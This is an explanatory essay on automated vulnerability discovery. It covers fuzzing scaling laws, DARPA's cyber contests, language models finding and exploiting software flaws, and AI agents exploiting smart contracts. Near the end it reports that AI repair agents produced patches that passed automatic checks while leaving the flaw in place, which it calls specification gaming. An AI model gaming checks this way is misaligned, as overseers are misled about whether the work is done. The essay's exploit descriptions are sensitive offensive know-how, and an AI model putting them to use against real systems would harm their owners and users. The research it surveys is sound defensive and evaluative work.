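Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by dividing all the times from their single-machine runs by 512, as if every machine could share its discoveries instantly. The result about known flaws therefore follows almost directly from the assumption, since five hours and 55 minutes divided by 512 is 42 seconds. The result about new flaws is more substantial because it depends on when the discoveries came in the real runs. Real machines would do worse than these estimates. In a preliminary test, 32 guided fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

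Shirai and colleagues describe a study of 32 C programs in which Liyanage and colleagues saw the same pattern. Coverage rose in a straight line against the logarithm of time, which means that going from one day to two adds about as much coverage as going from 100 days to 200.

### The arithmetic behind the law

The explanation begins with blind fuzzing. Suppose a random input triggers flaw i with probability p_i. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is:

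S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n], with the sum over every flaw i.

If one input in a million triggers a flaw, the chance of having found it is 1% after 10,000 inputs, 63% after a million, and almost 100% after 10 million. So at any point in a long search, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the common flaws and missed the very rare ones. New discoveries come mainly from the flaws in between, for which the expected number of inputs needed (1/p_i) is close to the number tried so far (n).

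Suppose that one input in 1,000 triggers the most common flaw, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the next, and so on without end. The formula gives about 4.3 flaws after 8,000 inputs, 5.3 after 16,000 and 6.3 after 32,000. Each doubling of the search finds about one more flaw, so a search a million times longer finds only about 20 more.

Böhme and Falk's law depends on flaws differing enormously in rarity, with a few common ones and many increasingly rare ones. If there were 100 flaws that each turned up once in 8,000 inputs, the fuzzer would find about 63 of them in 8,000 inputs, 86 in 16,000 and 98 in 32,000. Böhme and Falk infer that real flaws vary widely in rarity because simulations with such a spread gave curves much like their measurements, though they say the simulations aren't a proof. The formula applies strictly only to blind fuzzing, because a guided fuzzer's chance of hitting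 a particular flaw changes as its collection grows. For guided fuzzers, the evidence is the measurements themselves.

The same law makes the first few minutes of a search very productive. Klooster and colleagues (also described by Shirai and colleagues) found that fuzzing sessions of 10 to 30 minutes could be about as effective as much longer ones. OSS-Fuzz keeps finding bugs, partly because programmers keep writing new ones. Zhu and colleagues found that about 77% of some 23,000 bugs it reported were introduced by recent code changes.

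### A defender with 2.5 million machines

Böhme and Falk use their law to compare a defender with an attacker. In their example, Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and has stopped finding bugs. It moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five new critical bugs in a month, and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month. They say the attacker has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug with 5 million machines, and would find at most five with 250 million.

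The second figure follows from the law, because the attacker has multiplied Google's effort by 100, just as Google multiplied its own. But 15% looks too low. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs works out at 0.75 bugs per doubling. The formula also implies that an attacker who makes m random trials after a defender has made n will add whatever the defender would have found by continuing for another m. That comes to 0.75 × log₂(1 + m/n) bugs:

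| Attacker's machines | Expected new critical bugs | Rough chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2.5 million | 0.75 | 53% |
| 5 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| 250 million | 5 | 99% |

On these figures, a defender who searches first with far more machines is fairly safe from anyone using the same fuzzer. An attacker with as many machines as the defender has about an even chance of finding something. A criminal group probably can't match Google's computing power, but it doesn't need to if it can find software that nobody has fuzzed properly. Böhme and Falk note that it takes relatively few resources to find most of the vulnerabilities in an unfuzzed program.

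The law also assumes that both sides use the same method. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter for comments, several replied that the way to find new bugs was to build a better fuzzer. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that the difficulty of finding each bug isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. In the formula, a better method raises some of the p_i. An attacker or defender who got such a method first could quickly find flaws that would have taken the other side's fuzzer millions of years.

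Defenders probably couldn't solve the problem by finding every flaw. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, so organisations should concentrate on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in. Spring relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of flaw in its behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that any particular program has endless flaws, and people have proved some programs free of certain kinds. But a long tail of rare flaws would justify much the same advice.

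### What fuzzers miss

A fuzzer can run a flawed piece of code many times without trying the value that breaks it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives an example from a web server. One function divides by 4,312 minus the amount of padding in a request, so it crashes if the padding is exactly 4,312. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding the flaw. A padding of 4,311 reaches the same code as a padding of 7, so coverage can't guide a fuzzer towards 4,312, and the fuzzer can only find this flaw by guessing blindly.

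Some fuzzers try to meet narrow conditions by watching the values a program compares. That would help with a password check, but this function divides and never makes a comparison. A tester can make the fuzzer treat different ranges of padding as different paths, so that it gets feedback as the padding changes. Doing this for every variable would create far too many paths, so a person has to choose which variables matter, and that takes a little understanding of the program.

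Fuzzers also miss some flaws because they limit the size and running time of each input to stay fast. One flaw in libxml2 requires an input of over two gigabytes, but AFL limits inputs to one megabyte. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, appears only after a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero. Kevin Backhouse, who found it, wrote a demonstration that took 12 hours to run, whereas a fuzzer typically allows each input one to ten milliseconds.

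Other flaws survive because no fuzzer tests the code that contains them, so it would be unfair to blame random search for missing them. In December 2024, Antonio Morales of GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. Even so, OpenSSL contained a flaw that had probably been there for two decades, and Google said the existing human-written fuzz targets couldn't have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes another memory error in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for 25 years until somebody repaired a broken fuzz target.

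Logic flaws are a more basic problem, because a program can do something disastrous without crashing. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists a bug in go-jose, a library that checks digital signatures, that made it accept a forged signature under certain conditions. A fuzzer that detects only crashes could find a forgery that works and then discard it because nothing crashed.

Testers can write better tests to catch more kinds of flaws. In December 2021, Google extended its fuzzing to catch Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code by getting a program to log a specially written message. In 2022 it described work on finding broader classes of vulnerability beyond memory errors. Each new test lets a fuzzer search for one more kind of harm, but somebody must first think of that harm and describe it precisely enough for a computer to check. For Log4Shell, that happened only after the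 flaw became public. So the first premise of the argument holds up well for flaws that cause obvious failures, but much less well for flaws that only someone who knew the program's purpose would recognize.

### From a crash to an exploit

Most crashes are of limited use to an attacker. Shirai and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs, which found that 52% mainly harmed availability by making software crash, hang or run out of memory. These failures can matter if the software runs a hospital, but they don't let anyone steal data or take over the machine.

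In an early example from Miller and colleagues, random input exposed a flaw, but people had to understand it before they could design a more effective attack. The random characters included the string "!o%8f", which crashed one version of the Unix command shell. The researchers worked out that the shell was treating part of the user's text as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. They then wrote "!o%888888888f" by hand, which made most versions of the shell print spaces almost endlessly.

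To take over a machine, an attacker usually has to control what happens when a program fails. A processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register called the instruction pointer. If random input corrupts memory, that register may hold a meaningless address, and the program crashes. An attacker who can choose the address may get the program to run their own code instead.

The US military research agency DARPA tested how much of this machines could do by themselves in its Cyber Grand Challenge. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an article by the organisers, describes the rules. In the qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 unfamiliar programs, and an input that crashed a program counted as proof of a vulnerability. The final accepted two kinds of proof, both much more demanding. One had to crash the program with particular values, agreed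 beforehand, in the instruction pointer and one other register. The other had to extract four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data that changed every time the program started. A crash from random input would hardly ever meet either requirement.

In the final on 4 August 2016, seven systems spent almost ten hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own without human help, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would also play against human teams in that week's DEF CON hacking contest, where the programme's manager, Mike Walker, expected it to come last.

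*Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) quotes a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, giving the totals. The final used 82 sets of programs, all containing deliberate flaws, and the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of them. In at least five, they found flaws that the programmers hadn't intended. This is good evidence that automated search can exploit flaws that nobody modelled, although these were small programs written for a contest.

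Most of the flaws that the machines exploited were stack overflows, and Eagle thought that only one successful exploit involved genuine heap corruption. Both kinds of flaw let an input overwrite memory that it shouldn't. In a classic stack overflow, the input directly overwrites the address the program will return to, so the attacker only has to put the right address at the right point in the input. Heap corruption damages other data, and the attacker has to work out how the program will use that data later. The machines did much better where an exploit required less planning. They also had to handle unfamiliar, custom-made heaps.

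Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) but came third. Tyler Nighswander of the Mayhem team counted 15 successes for it and 11 for Mayhem, which had technical trouble for much of the contest (*CGC Wrapup Video*, 2017). The scoring multiplied attack, defence and reliable service, so a strong attacker could still lose.

Mayhem also did not rely on trial and error alone. In *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Musca lists Mayhem's methods of attack as fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and uses the program's own instructions to calculate which values would lead to a chosen result. Mayhem had an exact model of what each instruction would do, though it had no concept of a bank or a password. DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 on open-source software, and *SoK* (2026)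 lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its partners.

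## What changes when the searcher can read the code?

A fuzzer learns about a program only by running it. A large language model can also read the source code, guess what might go wrong, and write an input to check the guess. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a new Anthropic model search for bugs this way. Much of the software had already been fuzzed for years, so the two methods can be compared on the same programs.

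They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it reported a flaw or concluded that there wasn't one.

### The line that ran five million times

One of the programs was FFmpeg, which many video services use to decode video. In the H.264 format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices from zero and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Each entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535, and FFmpeg first fills the table with that number to mean "no slice yet". The slice counter can go higher than 65,535.

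An ordinary frame has only a few slices, so this does no harm. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, which is also the value for "no slice yet". FFmpeg then treats a part of the picture that doesn't exist as belonging to that slice, and writes outside the memory it should use.

The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Coverage gives a fuzzer hardly any guidance towards the right number, as with the web server that crashed only on a padding of 4,312. Even if each slice in a randomly generated frame had a 99% chance of being followed by another valid one, the chance of reaching 65,536 slices would be only about one in 10²⁸⁶.

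Someone reading the code can skip all of this by noticing that the counter can reach a number with a special meaning in the table. The model found this flaw and several others in several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes and would be hard to turn into an exploit. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can find flaws, but not that it can use them to cause harm.

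Reading also helps with logic flaws, which fuzzers tend to miss because nothing crashes. The model identified that a login function is supposed to keep strangers out, and it found ways for strangers to make themselves administrators of web applications. Carlini and colleagues warn that they can't check such findings as reliably as crashes. They withheld the details because nobody had fixed the flaws yet.

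### From a flaw to a working attack

The larger change was in exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. The test left out the sandbox that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw.

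They also ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused about 250 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two lowest steps and a handful on the next two, and it took full control of ten programs. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, but these programs were fully patched, and a fuzzer would have stopped at the crash.

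An attack on the operating system FreeBSD shows how understanding can replace guessing. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing server that let anyone on the internet take complete control of the machine. To reach the faulty code, an attacker needed a value that depended on the server's identity and start time. Guessing it could have taken up to 4.3 billion tries, as in the four-byte example. The model found that a server with a newer version of the file-sharing system would reveal its identity and approximate start time to anyone who asked, which left only a few guesses. The attack was also too long for the available space, so the model split it across six requests.

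Layered defences still stopped some attacks. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, Mythos Preview hadn't managed to exploit any of its flaws remotely. But when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. One flaw might let an attacker overwrite memory without knowing where anything is, while another reveals the addresses. Neither is much use alone, so a search that keeps only what works immediately would probably discard both.

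### Is this just a better search?

Carlini and colleagues ran an AI model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and let anyone crash a machine over the network. Triggering the flaw required a number that was both below one limit and above a higher one. This was possible because the computer's arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too far apart, so a number about two billion away from the expected range passed both tests.

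The runs cost under $20,000 in total, and the successful one cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight: "Like any search process, we can't know in advance which run will succeed." If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, the expected cost of finding it would be the cost of 1,000 runs.

The rest of the procedure also resembles fuzzing. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked on different files in parallel, starting with the highest-rated. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, detected memory errors, which gave the search a very reliable test of success. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

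A searcher that can read the code chooses its trials differently. A single run of the model can execute the program many times, so comparing money is fairer than comparing trials. The OpenBSD runs also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars. Google's fuzzing service needed roughly a trillion inputs per bug in its early months. If a rented processor costs five cents an hour and runs 1,000 inputs a second, a trillion inputs cost about $14,000. The programs and findings were different, and the processor figures are only illustrative. But the comparison suggests that reading the code reduces the number of attempts enormously and the cost much less, because each attempt costs far more.

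The Mythos results don't show that search without understanding is enough. The model ran a search, but it chose inputs based on an explanation of why they should work. That gave it more discoveries per trial and let it plan an exploit whose early steps achieved nothing by themselves.

Even if the model was not creative, writing exploits required far more understanding than a fuzzer has. Carlini and colleagues describe the work as mostly mechanical, because it combines well-known techniques, and they add that most human attackers work the same way. But combining those techniques requires knowing what each one does and when it applies.

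### Fuzzers and language models together

The August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that combined the two methods. Seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, though *SoK* later put the number at 25.

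| Team | Main way of finding flaws | Points for proving flaws | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many fuzzing and language-model methods | 79.6 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzing, with language models writing inputs | 52.4 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Language-model agents, with fuzzing | 54.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Many language-model strategies, with fuzzing | 52.3 | 153.7 |
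| Shellphish | Many fuzzing and language-model methods | 47.8 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly fuzzing | 70.1 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Mostly fuzzing | 1.5 | 9.6 |

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total cost as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The total works out to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, though it also covered repairs, and several teams often found the same flaw. DARPA's lower figure of $152 is the average cost per successful task, and a task could be as small as checking someone else's bug report.

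The final scores are a poor guide to which method works best, because several systems broke down. For example, Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and Trail of Bits and Theori may have run out of disk space. *SoK* therefore describes a separate laboratory test of ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing found 34 of them in 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $450 at five cents an hour. The researchers made the task easier by fuzzing only entry points they knew led to flaws.

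The competing systems found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Fifteen were in tasks that showed the systems a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look. Others required an input in a complicated format, or one that could pass through decompression or decoding. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs had stricter input requirements. Neither approach found flaws that required an input to pass through several cryptographic steps.

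Even a small amount of code reading may help a search a lot. The team 42-b3yond-6ug used language models mainly to write starting inputs for its fuzzers, yet it earned the second-most points in the contest for proving flaws. But the contest accepted a crash as proof, so it didn't test whether teams could turn a flaw into an exploit, which is where Mythos Preview later improved most on earlier models.

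### How good does the reader have to be?

Cheaper models might be able to do much of this work. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities and so competes with Anthropic's approach. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, with some background on where its input came from, and all eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the whole chain of events, but another called the code robust.

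The result looked weaker after someone tried one of the models on the repaired function and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but only one was also right about the repaired version every time. Three flagged the repaired version in every run, so their correct answers on the faulty version aren't evidence that they can recognise the flaw.

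Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, made the task harder by giving five models the whole file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of the 80 attempts on the two flaws produced a complete diagnosis. The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function, and the three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AISLE's tests shouldn't change anyone's estimate of Mythos Preview. That seems right about the first test, since choosing the function was most of the search.

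In a second, more impressive test, described in *System Over Model*, Fort fed all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel to one of OpenAI's cheapest models. For each file, the model wrote a short security briefing, looked for flaws, and then reviewed its own findings sceptically. Hundreds of findings survived this review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants, and several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. The whole project, including a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests, cost under $100.

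A weaker model can therefore make up for some of its weakness by reading everything. But Fort's instructions helped it by describing common kinds of flaw, much as Marks would expect a programmer to steer a search, and a more careful review had to separate the real findings from the mistakes. There is less evidence that small models can write exploits. When Fort asked them how to fit the FreeBSD attack into the available space, none suggested splitting it across several requests. Some suggested other methods, which Fort didn't test.

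### Nearly a thousand ways to take over Linux

The largest result since April is OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026), which describes an automated system that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote fixes for them. Each flaw allowed a user with an ordinary account to take full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or a little under $1,300 per flaw. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the run took 30 hours and reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in all. The system produced a working exploit for more than half of them, about one every two minutes.

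People were already discussing a third of these flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026). But the system used at least ten previously unknown techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). These techniques weaken the claim that models only recombine what people have already published. OpenAI also found that stronger models discovered more vulnerabilities, which wouldn't happen if the search depended only on the number of trials.

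### Who gains in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to eventually gain more than attackers, as they did from fuzzing, because developers can use the models to fix code before releasing it. They accept that attackers could have the advantage until then. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, and in October 2026 it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. Böhme and Falk's law suggests that this head start is valuable.

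In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, also written for AISLE, Vlcek disputes that cheaper discovery makes the world safer. A defender who uses the same public model as an attacker finds the same flaws at the same time, which Vlcek calls a tie, so flaws that only one party can find become more valuable. As evidence, Vlcek cites the rise in the highest price for an exploit from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. However, AISLE sells the sort of exclusive discovery that this argument recommends, and prices for phone exploits could also have risen because phones were getting harder to break into.

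The more immediate problem is that people can't fix flaws as fast as models find them. In April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found were still unpatched. By 13 November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed worldwide that year, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws found by Mythos. Rushed fixes also appeared to cause outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator.

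A fix can also help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Anyone who delays installing an update may now have much less time before an attack.

Models can write fixes too, but it is harder to design a test for a successful repair than for a crash. *SoK* describes an experiment in which two general-purpose repair agents worked on the contest's flaws. Between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Some stopped the crash without correcting the mistake that caused it, and others ended an endless loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions, which are both examples of specification gaming. The contest's two most successful teams did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches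 were wrong.

Formal verification can spare defenders from having to find and patch individual flaws before attackers find them. A person or model writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step. If the proof shows that a program never writes outside its memory, then no matter how long or clever the search is, the chance of triggering that kind of flaw in the fuzzing formula is zero.

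Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models could do much of that work, because a proof checker checks their proofs far more reliably than the available tests check their patches.

A proof about a program guarantees less than full security. It may cover only some ways of running the program, or only inputs up to a certain size. Somebody also has to choose the right property to prove. A signature-checking library that is proven never to misuse memory could still accept a forged signature.

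## Can trial and error exploit financial systems that run as public code?

Blockchain finance may be the easiest place to search for harmful exploits. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts, which hold money and move it according to fixed rules. They make loans and exchange currencies with no person to question a strange request. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) estimate that smart contracts hold over $111 billion and that their flaws have led to over $11 billion in losses.

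A searcher has nearly everything it needs here. The contracts' compiled code and balances are public, so anyone can copy the whole system onto their own computer and try things there at almost no cost. Success is easy to recognise because the searcher ends up with more money. On the real blockchain, a transaction that fails partway has no effect except that the sender loses a fee. This makes flash loans possible. A contract can lend millions of dollars without security because, if the borrower doesn't repay within the same transaction, the whole transaction fails and the loan is undone. This is probably the closest real finance gets to Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, a hypothetical device that resets time after every failure.

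Defenders often can't repair a flaw even when they know about it. Of the 541 real thefts that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected for their test *CyberChainBench*, only 153 involved contracts designed to let their owners replace the code.

### Copying whatever pays

A new transaction usually waits a few seconds in a public pool before it enters the ledger. The people who assemble the ledger generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. Anyone who sees a profitable transaction waiting can therefore get ahead of it by submitting a copy with a higher fee, which traders call front-running.

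Some bots try this with every transaction they see, whatever it is for:

1. The bot takes a pending transaction and replaces the sender's address with its own.
2. It runs the altered transaction on a private copy of the blockchain.
3. If it would end up with more money after fees, it submits the altered transaction with a higher fee. Otherwise it moves on to the next one.

*Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) describes how Robinson's team lost money to a bot of this kind while trying to rescue it. Somebody had accidentally sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a contract of the exchange Uniswap, and Robinson realised that anyone could withdraw them with a single call. The team expected bots to copy a simple rescue, so it hid the withdrawal inside its own contracts and split the rescue into two transactions that were meant to go through together. The second transaction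 was late, and within seconds of its reaching the pool of pending transactions, someone had made the same withdrawal and taken the money.

The tokens had been there for about eight hours. A program that called every function of every contract on a private copy of the blockchain could have found them without understanding anything. Apparently nobody was running one that covered this contract, though at least one bot was watching the pool. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), an early survey of front-running, reported that the practice was already happening "at a large scale".

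In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) measured how much a copier could earn. Many traders had begun to use contracts that only the owner can run, so a copier could not simply swap in their own address. The researchers therefore built a tool called APE, which finds where a copied transaction fails, makes its own version of the contract without the obstacle, and tries again. They tested it on every transaction on two blockchains from August 2021 to July 2022.

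| Blockchain | Transactions tested | Profitable to copy | Profit from swapping addresses | Extra profit from APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 431 million | 70,106 | $13.87 million | $135.08 million |
| BNB Smart Chain | 2.37 billion | 568,927 | $13.25 million | $29.45 million |

Each copy took 0.07 seconds on average. If failures took no longer than that, a single machine making one copy at a time could have worked through the year's Ethereum transactions in about 350 days. The profit estimates are probably too high, because Qin and colleagues assumed that the copy always ran before the original and that the victims didn't adapt. About $74 million of the total came from copying 35 known attacks. In those cases the copier would have taken money that an attacker was trying to steal, and a well-meaning copier could have returned it to its owners.

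On Ethereum, about one transaction in 6,000 was worth copying. That is a very high success rate for a search without understanding, because other people had already chosen the candidates. Qin and colleagues state that APE "cannot synthesize new attacks", and it can't copy all the old ones either. Their example is a vault that pays anyone who signs the request with their own key. The vault rejects a copied request because it carries the victim's signature, but someone who understood the rule would sign the request themselves. So these bots can take real money without understanding, but only after someone else has found the opportunity.

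### Looking for new sequences

A program that looks for its own opportunities has to select which contracts to call, in what order and with how much money. In *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021) chose 96 possible actions on three platforms, such as swapping one currency for another on Uniswap. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ ways to order all 96, and 7.4 billion sequences of two to five actions.

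Profit clearly shows whether an exploit worked, but it does little to guide the search, because a sequence of steps may make no money until the last one. If only one five-step sequence worked, blind search would take somewhat longer to find it than to guess the four-byte value in the earlier example, even if the right amounts were already known.

Zhou and colleagues used a few rules to cut the 7.4 billion sequences to 600. For example, a sequence had to begin by spending the currency the trader wanted more of and end by getting it back, and no step could undo the one just before it. A program called a theorem prover then checked whether any trade amounts would make the remaining sequences profitable. Someone who knew how trading works but nothing about any particular flaw could have written the rules.

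The researchers also built a simpler version that needs only current prices. It looks for loops of trades that end with more of the starting currency than they began with. On 150 days of past data, it would have earned about $1.64 million, compared with $621,000 for the theorem-prover version. But the simpler version's profit came from ordinary arbitrage, which Zhou and colleagues consider benign because it brings prices on different exchanges into line.

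Only the theorem-prover version could rediscover a real attack, the February 2020 attack on the trading platform bZx, which was worth about $480,000. The simpler version couldn't, because the attack's first step gives the trader nothing back and so can't be part of a loop. To find the attack, the researchers had to describe by hand how each platform worked, including the fact that bZx's price depended on Uniswap's, which the attacker had exploited. Because the attack was already public, the researchers could know what their description needed to contain.

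Choosing which actions to search was a large part of the work. The bZx attack had three steps, and 96 actions can be combined into only 857,280 three-step sequences without repeating an action. A blind search running 1,000 trials a second would try them all in 14 minutes, and this opportunity lasted 69 days. With 10,000 actions, there would be about a trillion sequences, and trying them all at the same rate would take 32 years. Either search would take much longer if it also had to find the right amounts.

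*FlashSyn* (Chen, Beillahi and Long, 2022) replaced the hand-written descriptions with trial and error. The tool tries each action thousands of times with different amounts and fits a formula to the results. It uses the formulas to look for profitable sequences, tests the best ones on a copy of the blockchain, and collects more data wherever a prediction was wrong. It found an attack on each of 12 platforms that thieves had already robbed. But the user still has to supply the list of actions. In the paper's main example, a theft of $24 million from the platform Harvest Finance, the list contained exactly the four actions the thief had used, so the tool only had to find the order and the amounts.

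More recent fuzzers for smart contracts have general knowledge about finance built in. *Smart Contract Fuzzing Towards Profitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes VERITE, which varies typical financial actions, checks for abnormal flows of money, and adjusts the inputs to increase the profit. *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that uses rules drawn from 441 articles reviewing bugs, because random calls rarely produce an attack that needs more than five steps in the right order. It found 220 new flaws in 15,132 contracts and 23 larger applications.

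### Agents that read the contract

A language model can supply much of this knowledge. Gervais and Zhou's system, A1, gives a model the address of a contract and tools for reading its code, writing an exploit and running it on a copy of the blockchain. After each failure, the model receives feedback on what went wrong and tries again, for up to five attempts in total. In one case, the first attempt failed because the model's account lacked permission to create tokens. The second got permission, but there was no market for the tokens. The third redeemed them through the platform's contract.

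A1 found exploits for 17 of 27 contracts that attackers had robbed, although four of the 17 made practically no money. The fuzzer from *ItyFuzz* (Shou, Tan and Sen, 2023) found exploits for ten. VERITE found them for all 27, but Gervais and Zhou took the cases from a list of VERITE's successes, so this is weak evidence that VERITE is better than A1. Gervais and Zhou think fuzzers still have an advantage where an exploit needs a lot of calculation. For example, A1 identified that one token's supposedly random payouts were predictable, but couldn't do the search needed to exploit them fully.

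In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built a larger test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts. The models might have remembered published accounts of old thefts, so the researchers also looked separately at thefts after the models' training data ended. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated that part with contracts from 12 newer thefts, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited all of them.

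| Test | Result | Money taken in simulation | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou: robbed contracts | 26 of 36 exploited | $9.33 million | $0.01 to $3.59 |
| Xiao and colleagues: contracts robbed after training | 19 of 34 exploited | $4.6 million | – |
| Cheng and colleagues: contracts robbed in 2026 | 12 of 12 exploited | $35 million | – |
| Huang and colleagues: 200 robbed contracts | 43.7% of the real thief's profit, on average | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
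| Xiao and colleagues: new contracts with no known flaws | 2 of 2,849 exploited | $3,694 | $1.22 |

A few contracts account for most of the money in some of these tests. One contract provided $8.59 million of A1's total, and two provided 92% of the $4.6 million. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested also started with information about which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had.

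The newer models did better mainly by choosing better attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight tries, and Mythos Preview took about 75% more money than the next best model. Xiao and colleagues found that extra tries helped recent models less than they helped models from a year earlier.

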